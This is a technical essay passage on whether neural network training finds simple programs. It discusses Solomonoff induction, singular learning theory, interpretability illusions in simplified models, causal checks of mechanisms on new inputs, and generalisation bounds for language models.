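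The commenter then reread the post with "Solomonoff induction" in place of "program synthesis" and asked, in effect, whether people didn't already believe this, and what else networks could be doing if they reuse parts and have a limited number of weights. The commenter expected networks to be about as modular as living things, with many odd dependencies between parts, and to find "a simple-ish solution but not the simplest". This weak form of the hypothesis is plausible and hardly controversial among people who already think this way, but the stronger comparison with Solomonoff's ideal needs evidence.

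Another commenter objected that every network of a given architecture is a program of the same length, namely the number of weights times the bits in each. On this view, Furman should speak of simple functions instead of short programs, especially since a network's answers on new inputs depend only on the function it computes.

Furman answered that gradient descent acts on an implementation, and two implementations of the same function can respond differently to training. For example, a network with weights $a$ and $b$ that outputs $abx$ computes $6x$ both when $a=2$ and $b=3$ and when $a=6$ and $b=1$. If the target changes slightly, a small step of gradient descent changes the product $ab$ in proportion to $a^2+b^2$, which is 13 in the first case and 37 in the second. The second network therefore adapts almost three times as fast.

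This establishes that the function alone can't determine what training does next, but not that the extra information is a program. To show that, Furman needs a definition of the effective program, and he says he doesn't have a complete one.

### Whether messy networks count against the hypothesis

Researchers seldom find programs in the trained networks they examine, most of which look messy. Furman argues that this doesn't rule out that training produces programs, and cites *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied methods from brain research to a simulated MOS 6502, a chip that ran early video games. They disabled transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped only one game from starting, which might tempt an investigator to call one of them "the Donkey Kong transistor". Such results revealed almost nothing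 about how the chip works, even though it certainly runs programs.

Furman thinks interpretability researchers may be making the same mistake by looking for the program at the level of single neurons. He suspects the clean examples are clean because something forced them to be, such as the modular addition network's small size and heavy weight decay.

The microprocessor study shows that failing to find a program is weak evidence against one. But engineers designed the microprocessor to run programs, and whether networks run them is in dispute. Also, if a readable circuit counts as evidence for the hypothesis and an unreadable one doesn't count against it, examining more networks can never refute it. Saying that the program is in a form we don't yet recognise wouldn't help, because Sutter and colleagues proved that, with a flexible enough map, one can find almost any program in almost any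 network that solves the task.

The hypothesis that training searches for simple programs can still be tested if researchers commit to their predictions beforehand. Huang and colleagues did something like this with the language C-RASP, and their predictions about generalisation to longer inputs largely held. Measuring simplicity by the number of rules in an ALTA program failed a similar test. Both tests concern particular languages for particular networks, and nobody has a comparable test for "simple programs" in general.

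### No sharp borders between programs

Furman leaves two problems open. One is that programs are discrete, while a network's weights are continuous. Changing one instruction can make a program do something quite different, but a tiny change to the weights changes the network's behaviour only a little.

Suppose a network outputs

$$y=f(x)+s\,g(x)$$

where $g$ is a subroutine with a thousand weights of its own and $s$ is one more weight. At $s=1$, the network clearly uses the subroutine, and at $s=0$ it doesn't. Between the two, its behaviour changes smoothly, and no value such as 0.3 or 0.01 marks the moment when the subroutine disappears. One can't simply divide the space of weights into regions and assign a program to each.

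At exactly $s=0$, however, changing the subroutine's thousand weights no longer affects the output. Furman calls such a point degenerate. Degeneracy also occurs when neurons never fire, or when a change to one weight can cancel a change to another. Furman thinks degeneracies may be where a program's structure shows up in continuous weights, because they let a large network behave exactly like a smaller one.

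### Why gradient descent would find them

The other open problem is why gradient descent should lead to good programs. Solomonoff's method considers every program at once, whereas gradient descent starts at one point and repeatedly takes a small step in a direction that lowers the loss, using no information about the rest of the space.

Training doesn't always search for simple programs. A program that computes the parity of $k$ particular digits in a string of $n$ digits is short, because it only has to list those $k$ digits. But gradient descent needs on the order of $n^k$ steps to find it. For 50 digits, that is about 125,000 steps if three of them matter and about 10¹⁷ if ten do. One commenter recalled an experiment in which a network had to compute the parity of several simple judgements about images. Training failed at about four judgements, but it worked with up to 20 when the network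 also received the right answer to each judgement.

A more extreme case comes from cryptography. Pseudorandom functions have short code, but their outputs look random to anyone without the key. If ordinary training could learn these functions quickly, an attacker could use it to tell their outputs from random ones and break the encryption that relies on them. So, assuming this encryption is secure, gradient descent can't find some short programs in any reasonable time, even though Solomonoff's method would find them from little data.

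Furman accepts both examples, and they mean the second premise needs a qualification. At best, training finds programs that are both simple and reachable by small improvements. He thinks there is a good chance that a Bayesian account, which leaves out the search, provides about 80% of the explanation.

He looks for the rest of the explanation in how weights determine the network's function. With squared error, the loss is bowl-shaped as a function of the outputs, but this is also true of polynomial regression, so whatever makes networks special must lie mostly in the map from weights to outputs. He suggests that programs that share parts may be neighbours under this map, and that simple programs may lie on the way to more complex ones, which would let gradient descent build a program piece by piece. He calls this speculative, and it assumes that details such as the choice of optimiser matter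 little.

### What singular learning theory offers

Furman's main hope for making these ideas precise is singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. It describes how degeneracy affects Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as data arrive.

Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, $\lambda$. For a network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, each between −1 and 1, we can ask what share of all settings has a loss within 0.0001 of the minimum.

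| Loss above the minimum | Share of settings (%) | λ |
|---|---|---|
| $a^2+b^2$ | 0.008 | 1 |
| $a^2$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| $a^2b^2$ | 5.6 | 1/2 |

In the first row, both weights have to be right. In the second, $b$ has no effect. The third is the loss of the network $abx$ when the correct output is always 0, which the network gives if either weight is 0. As the threshold $t$ shrinks, the share of settings falls roughly like $t^{\lambda}$, so a small $\lambda$ means that many settings do nearly as well as the best one. For a network without degeneracies, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights. The last two rows have the same $\lambda$, but a second quantity, the multiplicity $m$, is 1 in the second row and 2 in the third.

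Watanabe proved that, after $n$ examples, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data is

$$F_n=nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O(1)$$

where $L_n(w_0)$ is the average loss of the best weights. One can compare two regions of weights in the same way, and the region with the lower $F_n$ has the higher probability. If both fit the data equally well, the one with the smaller $\lambda$ wins in the long run.

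A region that fits the data slightly worse can still be more probable when there are few examples. Suppose that one solution has $\lambda=2$ and an average loss of 0.01, and another has $\lambda=10$ and no loss. Ignoring the smaller terms, they score 24 and 69 after 1,000 examples, and since a lower score means a higher probability, the first solution is far more probable. After 10,000 examples they score 118 and 92, so the second is more probable. This is a mathematical version of the idea that a learner starts with a crude procedure and moves to a more complex one when the data justify it.

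### Turing machines with reading errors

*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) connects these ideas to programs for Turing machines, a simple theoretical model of a computer. A Turing machine reads one symbol at a time from a tape. Its code is a table of rules, each determining what to write, which state to enter and which way to move.

To make the codes continuous, they imagine a second machine that looks up the rules and sometimes misreads them. Each entry in the rule table then becomes a set of probabilities. An ordinary program is a point where every entry is certain, and making an error slightly more likely is a step away from that point. For a program that gives only right answers, the curvature of the loss in each direction depends on how often a single misreading leads to a wrong answer.

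Their worked example is a machine that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. It has six rules, and there are 30 ways to get one entry wrong. They ran it for two steps on six inputs. The second machine consults each entry several times, so the table below counts the separate misreadings that change the answer. Only six of the 30 errors ever do:

| Error | A | B | AB | BA | AA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
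| Accepts on reading a blank | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails to accept on reading an A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes back to "reject" after accepting | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Accepts on reading a B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Stays at a B instead of moving right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves left from a B instead of right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second, fifth and sixth rows are multiples of one another, because all three errors matter only for BA. They count as one independent direction, so the loss curves in four of the 30 directions. This pattern reflects how the program works. For example, the rule that keeps the machine in its accepting state has its own direction, because an error there spoils every string that starts with A.

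Murfet and Troiani also prove that a program with separate branches for two kinds of input leaves a recognisable block of zeros in the curvature. Another result concerns programs that correct reading errors. If one allows only $d$ kinds of error and the program corrects any combination of up to $C$ of them, then

$$\lambda\le\frac{d}{2(C+1)}$$

In the example, the 24 harmless errors are harmless one at a time, so $C=1$ and the bound for those directions is 6 instead of 12.

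Simplicity in this sense is closer to robustness than to brevity. Extra instructions that correct errors make a program longer, but they might lower $\lambda$, depending on which errors one allows. Two programs that compute the same function can also have different learning coefficients, so Bayesian learning can favour one over the other. Furman's hypothesis requires this kind of preference, which a measure of functions can't provide. But the geometry depends on the choice of universal machine, how one models the errors and the number of steps, much as program length depends on the choice of language.

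### From Bayesian learning back to Solomonoff

Troiani and Murfet connect $\lambda$ to program length itself. They construct a single program that imitates a Bayesian model. The program chooses a random cell in a grid of weights, generates some data from the weights at the cell's centre, then moves to a smaller cell inside it and repeats. The cells shrink fast enough that the error in the log-probability at step $t$ is at most $1/t^2$. These errors add up to less than $\pi^2/6$ however long the program runs, so the probability it gives any data is within a factor of about 5 of the Bayesian model's.

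This program is one of those in Solomonoff's sum, so the earlier guarantee applies to it. For data $X^n$ that consist of $n$ independent draws, it gives

$$-\log M(X^n)\le F_n+c$$

where $F_n$ is the quantity in Watanabe's formula and the constant $c$ includes the length of the program that describes the model. Since $F_n$ contains the term $\lambda\log n$, the number of bits that Solomonoff's method needs for the data has an upper limit in which $\lambda$ plays the part of a cost for complexity.

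The inequality guarantees only that Solomonoff's method does about as well as Bayesian learning with any suitable model, as one would expect of a method that includes every program. Furman's hypothesis requires something closer to the reverse, that learning with a neural network does nearly as well as Solomonoff's method, and the theorem does not support that.

The proofs also cover a narrow range of learners. The theorem about Solomonoff's method requires a model that a computer can approximate to any accuracy and that never gives any outcome a probability near zero. The results about program structure are for noisy Turing machines, and Murfet and Troiani offer the extension to neural networks as a hypothesis. All these results describe Bayesian learning, which takes every setting of the weights into account, while gradient descent follows one path. Furman suggests that degeneracy may also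 slow gradient descent, because the gradient is zero in any direction that doesn't change the output, so a network that reaches a degenerate region tends to stay there. He warns against concluding too quickly that this amounts to a simplicity bias. A preference for small $\lambda$ favors simple programs only if small $\lambda$ corresponds to simplicity, and nobody has proved that it does for transformers.

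## Whether a program in the weights explains generalisation

When a language model completes "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana", one might ask why it gave this answer, why it succeeds on thousands of similar sentences it never saw in training, or why training produced weights that can do this. A program description helps answer each question to a different degree.

A single answer is the easiest to explain, because a researcher can change an internal state during the run and see whether the answer changes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that has complied with a harmful request. Finding a change to its internal state that would have made it refuse explains that run, but the same change might not work on another prompt. A researcher can also explain a memorised answer this way, by identifying the row of the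 table it came from.

Most interpretability researchers want to explain more than a network's individual answers. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that an explanation of a network should show how, and in which ways, it generalises. Even a complete account of what the weights compute might not explain why training produced them, because that is a question about their history.

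### An argument in three premises

The case for explaining success on unseen inputs by a program runs as follows:

1. On familiar inputs, the network implements a program P.
2. P also gives the right answers on new inputs.
3. On those new inputs, the network still follows P.
4. The network is therefore right on the new inputs, and it is right because it implements P.

"Familiar" inputs are those that researchers used to find and test the description.

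Even on familiar inputs, the evidence rarely singles out one program. Joshi and colleagues point out that if switching off a circuit changes a model's behaviour, this shows that the circuit has an effect on the tested prompts, but not that it is the only mechanism involved. They want researchers to state which hypotheses their evidence can't distinguish. For this argument, the ambiguity matters only when the remaining candidates give different outputs on new inputs, as the counting and flipping programs for parity do if the counting program's table stops at 20. Geiger, Harding and Icard's proposal to trust only maps that carry over to new cases would rule out some candidates, but it does so by testing the network on new inputs, which falls under the third premise.

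The easiest premise to check is that P is right on new inputs, because researchers can run P without the network. They can test it on millions of inputs or prove it correct. The D-RASP program for copying distinct tokens is correct at any length. The extracted program for running totals fails on longer lists, so it can explain why the network fails to generalise but not why it succeeds.

For much of what language models do, however, no suitable P exists. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao et al., 2025) treats the recall of facts as a lookup table. A model can use the table to answer a reworded question about Poland's capital, but if a country is missing from the table, the other rows don't contain its capital. For a task like continuing a story, nobody can define the right answer.

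The remaining premise, that the network still follows P on new inputs, is the hardest to establish.

### Simplified models that stop matching

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests a method researchers often use to study networks. They simplify a network's internal states, for example by keeping only the few directions in which they vary most, and then interpret the simplified version. That interpretation is reliable only if the simplified network behaves like the original.

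Two-layer transformers were trained on 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and at most ten brackets open at once. They had to predict closing brackets whose opening partners were at least ten positions back. They seem to have learned a method that people had already written by hand, in which the first layer computes how deeply each bracket is nested and the second finds the most recent unmatched opening bracket at the current depth.

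The researchers then simplified the second layer's attention. One version kept only four dimensions of the queries and keys, chosen using a sample of training strings. Another put all the attention on the highest-scoring position.

| Test strings | Original network | Four dimensions | All attention on one position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket patterns seen in training | Perfect | Nearly 100% the same predictions | Matches the original |
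| New patterns | Almost perfect | Often differs from the original | Matches the original |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% right | Often differs from the original | Slightly more accurate than the original |

Both versions looked like excellent descriptions of the network on familiar patterns. But someone who studied the four-dimensional version would have expected the network to generalise worse than it does, and someone who studied the other version would have expected it to handle deep nesting better than it does.

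The simplified states seem to keep coarse information, such as whether a depth is odd or even, and lose finer distinctions. Suppose an attention head attends to the most recent opening bracket at an even depth. After `( [ { }`, the next bracket to close is `[`, at depth 2, and the head attends to it. After `( [ { < > }`, the next bracket to close is still `[`, but the head attends to `<`, at depth 4. A test set with few strings like the second would hardly reveal the problem.

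The same thing happened in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. The researchers simplified one attention head at a time, and the simplified models matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for names that had already appeared in the code, where simplifying one head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. The researchers counted only characters that the original model predicted correctly, so every disagreement was an error by the simplified model. The details lost in the simplification therefore mattered most for generalisation.

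These were small models, and the stand-ins were simplified networks rather than programs with named steps. Choosing the dimensions from a wider range of inputs might close some of the gaps. But Friedman and colleagues warn that this kind of simplification could still discard a feature that matters for generalisation but accounts for little of the variation in a network's states. The D-RASP extractions avoid part of the problem because their tests included inputs longer than those in training.

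### Checking the mechanism on new inputs

Huang and colleagues used the premise to predict mistakes. They studied Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on tasks in which researchers had already located some variables. In the task with Juana and Kristi, one variable records whether the right name is the first or the second. To check a new prompt, they copied the state that holds this variable from the new prompt into several familiar ones. If the model then chose the name in the position that was right for the new prompt, it had probably computed the variable correctly on that prompt. If not, they predicted that its answer to the new prompt was wrong.

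Using names from another language cut the model's accuracy on this task from 98% to 83%. Given one right and one wrong answer, the check ranked the right one higher 99.7% of the time. The model's confidence, measured by the probability of its answer, did so 77% of the time. Across five tasks and ten kinds of change to the inputs, the check was the best predictor in eight cases. It did worse than confidence on longer prompts in an instruction-following task whose mechanism researchers only partly understand.

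This is good evidence for the link between following a program and being right. But the check requires running the model on each new input, so researchers can't use it to predict which inputs will disrupt the mechanism. Also, some variables in early layers had high interchange accuracy but barely helped to predict mistakes, probably because the model computes them whether or not its final answer is right.

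Small changes to a prompt often leave a mechanism intact. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested the same kind of name task with the places and objects replaced by words such as "harbor" and "coin". The most important attention head had almost the same effect as before (1.07 compared with 1.02), although some finer-grained features worked less well. Rewording the whole sentence is a harder test, and it reduced accuracy to 71% in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

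The mechanism can also change within what looks like a single task. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) had the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 add two numbers of one to eight digits each. For each of the 64 combinations of lengths, Sun ranked about 79,000 connections in the model by how much they mattered, then compared the rankings. Combinations with similar rankings formed about five groups. Sums with the longer number first were in a different group from those with the longer number second, and swapping the two lengths sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%. Accuracy fell steeply between some neighbouring groups but declined smoothly within each one.

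Gemma may use one method with varying success, since the groups had many important parts in common and a ranking of connections doesn't identify a program. Even so, a researcher who worked out how the model adds two six-digit numbers would have little reason to assume that it adds a six-digit and a seven-digit number the same way.

### What the program adds

The argument may also have a logical problem. If researchers have to run the network on new inputs to confirm that it follows P there, they can already see that its answers are right, so P describes the network's success without having predicted it.

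The description explains more about generalisation when researchers can work out from the weights that the network will follow the described steps on inputs they haven't run. They have done this for a few small networks using compact proofs. A description also helps when it predicts an unexpected failure, as it did for the sparse model that closes too few brackets in long lists. In both cases, the description supports a claim about new inputs that past accuracy alone would not support.

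If a network generalises because it implements P, it would also generalise worse when P's steps were disrupted. The damage to repeated names in unfamiliar programming languages fits this well. If the network generalised equally well without the supposed steps, P would not explain its success, even if its outputs closely matched P's.

### Generalising without a program

Some explanations of generalisation don't mention steps inside the network. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that a model can generalise well if it is flexible enough to fit almost any data but is biased towards simple solutions among those that fit. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias.

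His main example is a polynomial with a very high order, such as 150. A penalty on each coefficient grows with the power of $x$ it multiplies:

$$\text{loss}=\text{misfit to the data}+\sum_j \gamma^{\,j}w_j^2,\qquad \gamma>1$$

If the data lie on a line, the good fit with the smallest penalty is a line, so the high powers get coefficients near zero. The polynomial can still fit every point of pure noise by using the high powers. This is a small version of the experiment in which image classifiers learned random labels perfectly but generalised from true ones. Wilson also reproduced a version of that experiment using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that isn't a neural network, on the same images with some of the labels altered.

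A theorem makes the idea precise. Let $h$ be a trained model, $\hat R(h)$ its average error on $n$ independent training examples and $R(h)$ its expected error on new examples from the same distribution. Before seeing the data, assign every possible model a weight $P(h)$, so that the weights add up to at most 1. The chance that the following inequality fails is then no more than $\delta$:

$$R(h)-\hat R(h)\le\Delta\left(\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{1}{\delta\,P(h)}\right)^{1/2}$$

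where $\Delta$ is the range of possible errors, which is 1 if an answer is simply right or wrong. As in Solomonoff induction, one can give more weight to models with shorter descriptions. For a model that compresses to a file of $C$ bits, $\log\frac{1}{P(h)}$ is then at most $C\log 2+2\log C$. There are few short files, so it is unlikely that one of them fits many examples by luck.

Suppose a classifier gets all of its 50,000 training images right and we want a guarantee with 95% confidence:

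| Compressed size of the classifier (bits) | Largest possible error on new images (%) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 26 |
| 166,000 | 107 |

The first two sizes are invented. The last is roughly the size needed to store 50,000 random labels from ten categories, and an error of "at most 107%" guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore separates true labels from random ones without reference to how the classifier works. Bounds for real networks can also be informative. Wilson cites an error bound of 16.6% for a network with millions of parameters that classifies photographs into ten categories.

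### A bound for language models

The tokens in a text depend on one another, so this theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, prove a version that does. Let $N$ be the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, $V$ the size of the vocabulary and $b$ the number of bits that store each parameter after rounding. With high probability,

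$$R\le \hat R+\mathcal{C}\log V+\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal{C}}+\sqrt{2\mathcal{C}}+(\hat R_q-\hat R),\qquad \mathcal{C}\approx\frac{N}{D}\,b\log 2$$

Here $\hat R$ is the original model's training loss, and $R$ is the expected loss of a rounded version that also mixes a little random guessing into its predictions. $\mathcal{C}$ is the compressed size of the model per training token. Finzi and colleagues give an example with 20 training tokens per parameter, three bits per parameter and 50,000 possible tokens, and round $\mathcal{C}$ to 1/9:

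| Term | Source of the extra loss | Size |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{C}\log V$ | Complexity, multiplied by the loss from random guessing | 1.22 |
| $\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal{C}}$ | Variation in the loss between tokens | 0.03 |
| $\sqrt{2\mathcal{C}}$ | Mixing in random guesses, which keeps the loss finite | 0.47 |
| $\hat R_q-\hat R$ | Rounding the weights | 0.10 |

The total is about 1.8, so if the training loss is 2, the loss on new tokens is at most 3.8, compared with about 11 for random guessing. The bound is loose, since real language models do almost as well on new text as on their training text, but it rules out pure memorisation.

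The bound also predicts that larger models have a smaller gap between training and test loss, if the number of training tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters. In the larger Pythia models, the loss varied less between tokens, and rounding the weights raised the loss less. Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much information a model stores during training. They took the loss on each token when it was first used in training, subtracted the final model's loss on that token, and added up the differences. The total grew roughly as the square root of the model's size, so larger models store less information per training token.

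The guarantee covers only how well the model would predict a newly drawn next token after each context in the training data. It doesn't cover new contexts, let alone longer ones. Finzi and colleagues also acknowledge that their argument shows what follows if the complexity is low, but doesn't explain why it is low.

### Whether these explanations compete

A generalisation bound limits a network's average error on new inputs of the same kind, while we can use a program description to predict which inputs the network will get wrong, including inputs of another kind. For a network trained on the parity of strings of up to 20 digits, a bound might guarantee a low average error on new strings of up to 20 digits. The bound would hold whether the network counts the 1s or flips its answer at each 1, but we need to know which it does to predict its answer on a string with twenty-three 1s.

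The explanations do conflict over how to interpret success on ordinary held-out data. Wilson's polynomial succeeds on such data without an algorithm, so a network's success there does not show that it has found one.

A network that runs a short program should compress well, and the program would then explain why the generalisation bound is tight. But a network that compresses well need not run such a program, because a compressed file need not contain any steps a person could follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file doesn't obviously provide more understanding than the original file. Strictly speaking, the bound for language models also applies to the rounded model rather than the original. The bracket experiments show that a simplified network can match the original on familiar inputs but not on new ones.

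Wilson himself thinks that neural networks are unusual in learning which inputs to treat as similar. Two photographs of faces turned by the same angle may have very different pixels, yet a network can learn to represent them alike. It can recognise a 60-degree turn after training only on angles far from 60 degrees. This kind of generalisation depends on what the network computes internally, which can't be determined from the file size.

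### What would make a program a good explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that networks which generalise contain explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract. They propose that a valid mechanistic explanation must

- concern the network itself, and not the software around it;
- refer to things that really exist in the network;
- trace an unbroken causal chain from input to output;
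- make predictions that could turn out false.

These criteria suit the question of how a network gets its answers better than the question of why training produced its weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the efficiency account of grokking doesn't meet the second criterion, because it relies on a hypothesised measure of efficiency. Yet that account predicted ungrokking, which a description of the finished circuit alone would not have done.

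They also distinguish matching a network's outputs from explanatory faithfulness, which requires matching its intermediate states layer by layer. Even this stricter standard applies only to a stated distribution of inputs, so an explanation can meet it perfectly on the training data without showing that the network works the same way on other inputs.

Their central conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, is that people can understand the algorithms networks use to generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless this is true, but that doesn't make it more likely. The D-RASP results support it for small networks that generalise to longer inputs. The sorting program that Friedman, Wettig and Chen extracted is accurate but combines many heuristics, so it supports the conjecture only if understanding every rule counts as understanding the algorithm.

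*Evaluating Explanations* offers criteria for choosing between valid explanations. Accuracy is the probability an explanation assigns to the data researchers used to build it, and fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to data they collect later. An explanation is "hard to vary" if no small edit increases its log-accuracy minus its complexity. For example, adding an exception that takes 20 bits to describe but improves the fit to the data by only 5 bits makes an explanation worse overall.

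The parity networks trained on answers alone show why fruitfulness matters. "It flips its answer at every 1" is a short description that fits the networks on strings of up to 20 digits, but not on strings with more than 20 ones. Simplicity is therefore a virtue only if the description still fits the network. *Evaluating Explanations* lists simplicity, connecting separate observations and appealing to general laws as qualities that current methods neglect.

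### Why a mechanism forms

None of these criteria explains why training produced one mechanism rather than another. The starting weights, the data and the update rule determine the result, and researchers can record every step. But that record explains the weights only in a trivial sense, just as Mody's 60 lines of Python explain little of what GPT-2 has learned. A useful explanation would identify which features of the data, architecture and training method led to the mechanism, and which could have been different without changing it.

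In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) say that such a theory is emerging, and they call it learning mechanics. They expect it to be a mathematical theory of training that makes quantitative predictions experiments can test. They compare it to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Interpretability researchers have mostly described the mechanisms in networks, and learning mechanics should explain how and why those mechanisms form, much as evolution explains why organisms have their organs.

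They agree with Wilson that deep networks favour simple functions, and they find the view of learning as compression insightful. In their opinion, neither account yet explains how training creates this preference or carries out this compression. A program's correctness can't explain it either, since the correct seven-rule program for parity fitted inside one of the ALTA networks but training didn't find it.

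Parts of the theory already work. Researchers can calculate how some training settings should change as a network gets wider, so engineers can tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it for a large one. For some simplified networks, researchers can describe the whole course of learning mathematically. But of the two main kinds of solvable model, deep linear networks can learn only linear functions of their inputs, and kernel methods don't learn their own features. Simon and colleagues accept that language models are far more complicated than anything the theory now covers, and that researchers won't be able to use the theory alone to work out what a mechanism means in terms of a task.

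One of their open questions is whether training minimises some precise measure of complexity and, if so, whether the circuits that interpretability researchers find are solutions to that minimisation problem. If both are true, programs would be directly connected to training, and researchers might be able to predict a mechanism before looking for it in the weights. They say that theorists have so far described the preference for simple functions precisely only in highly specific settings.
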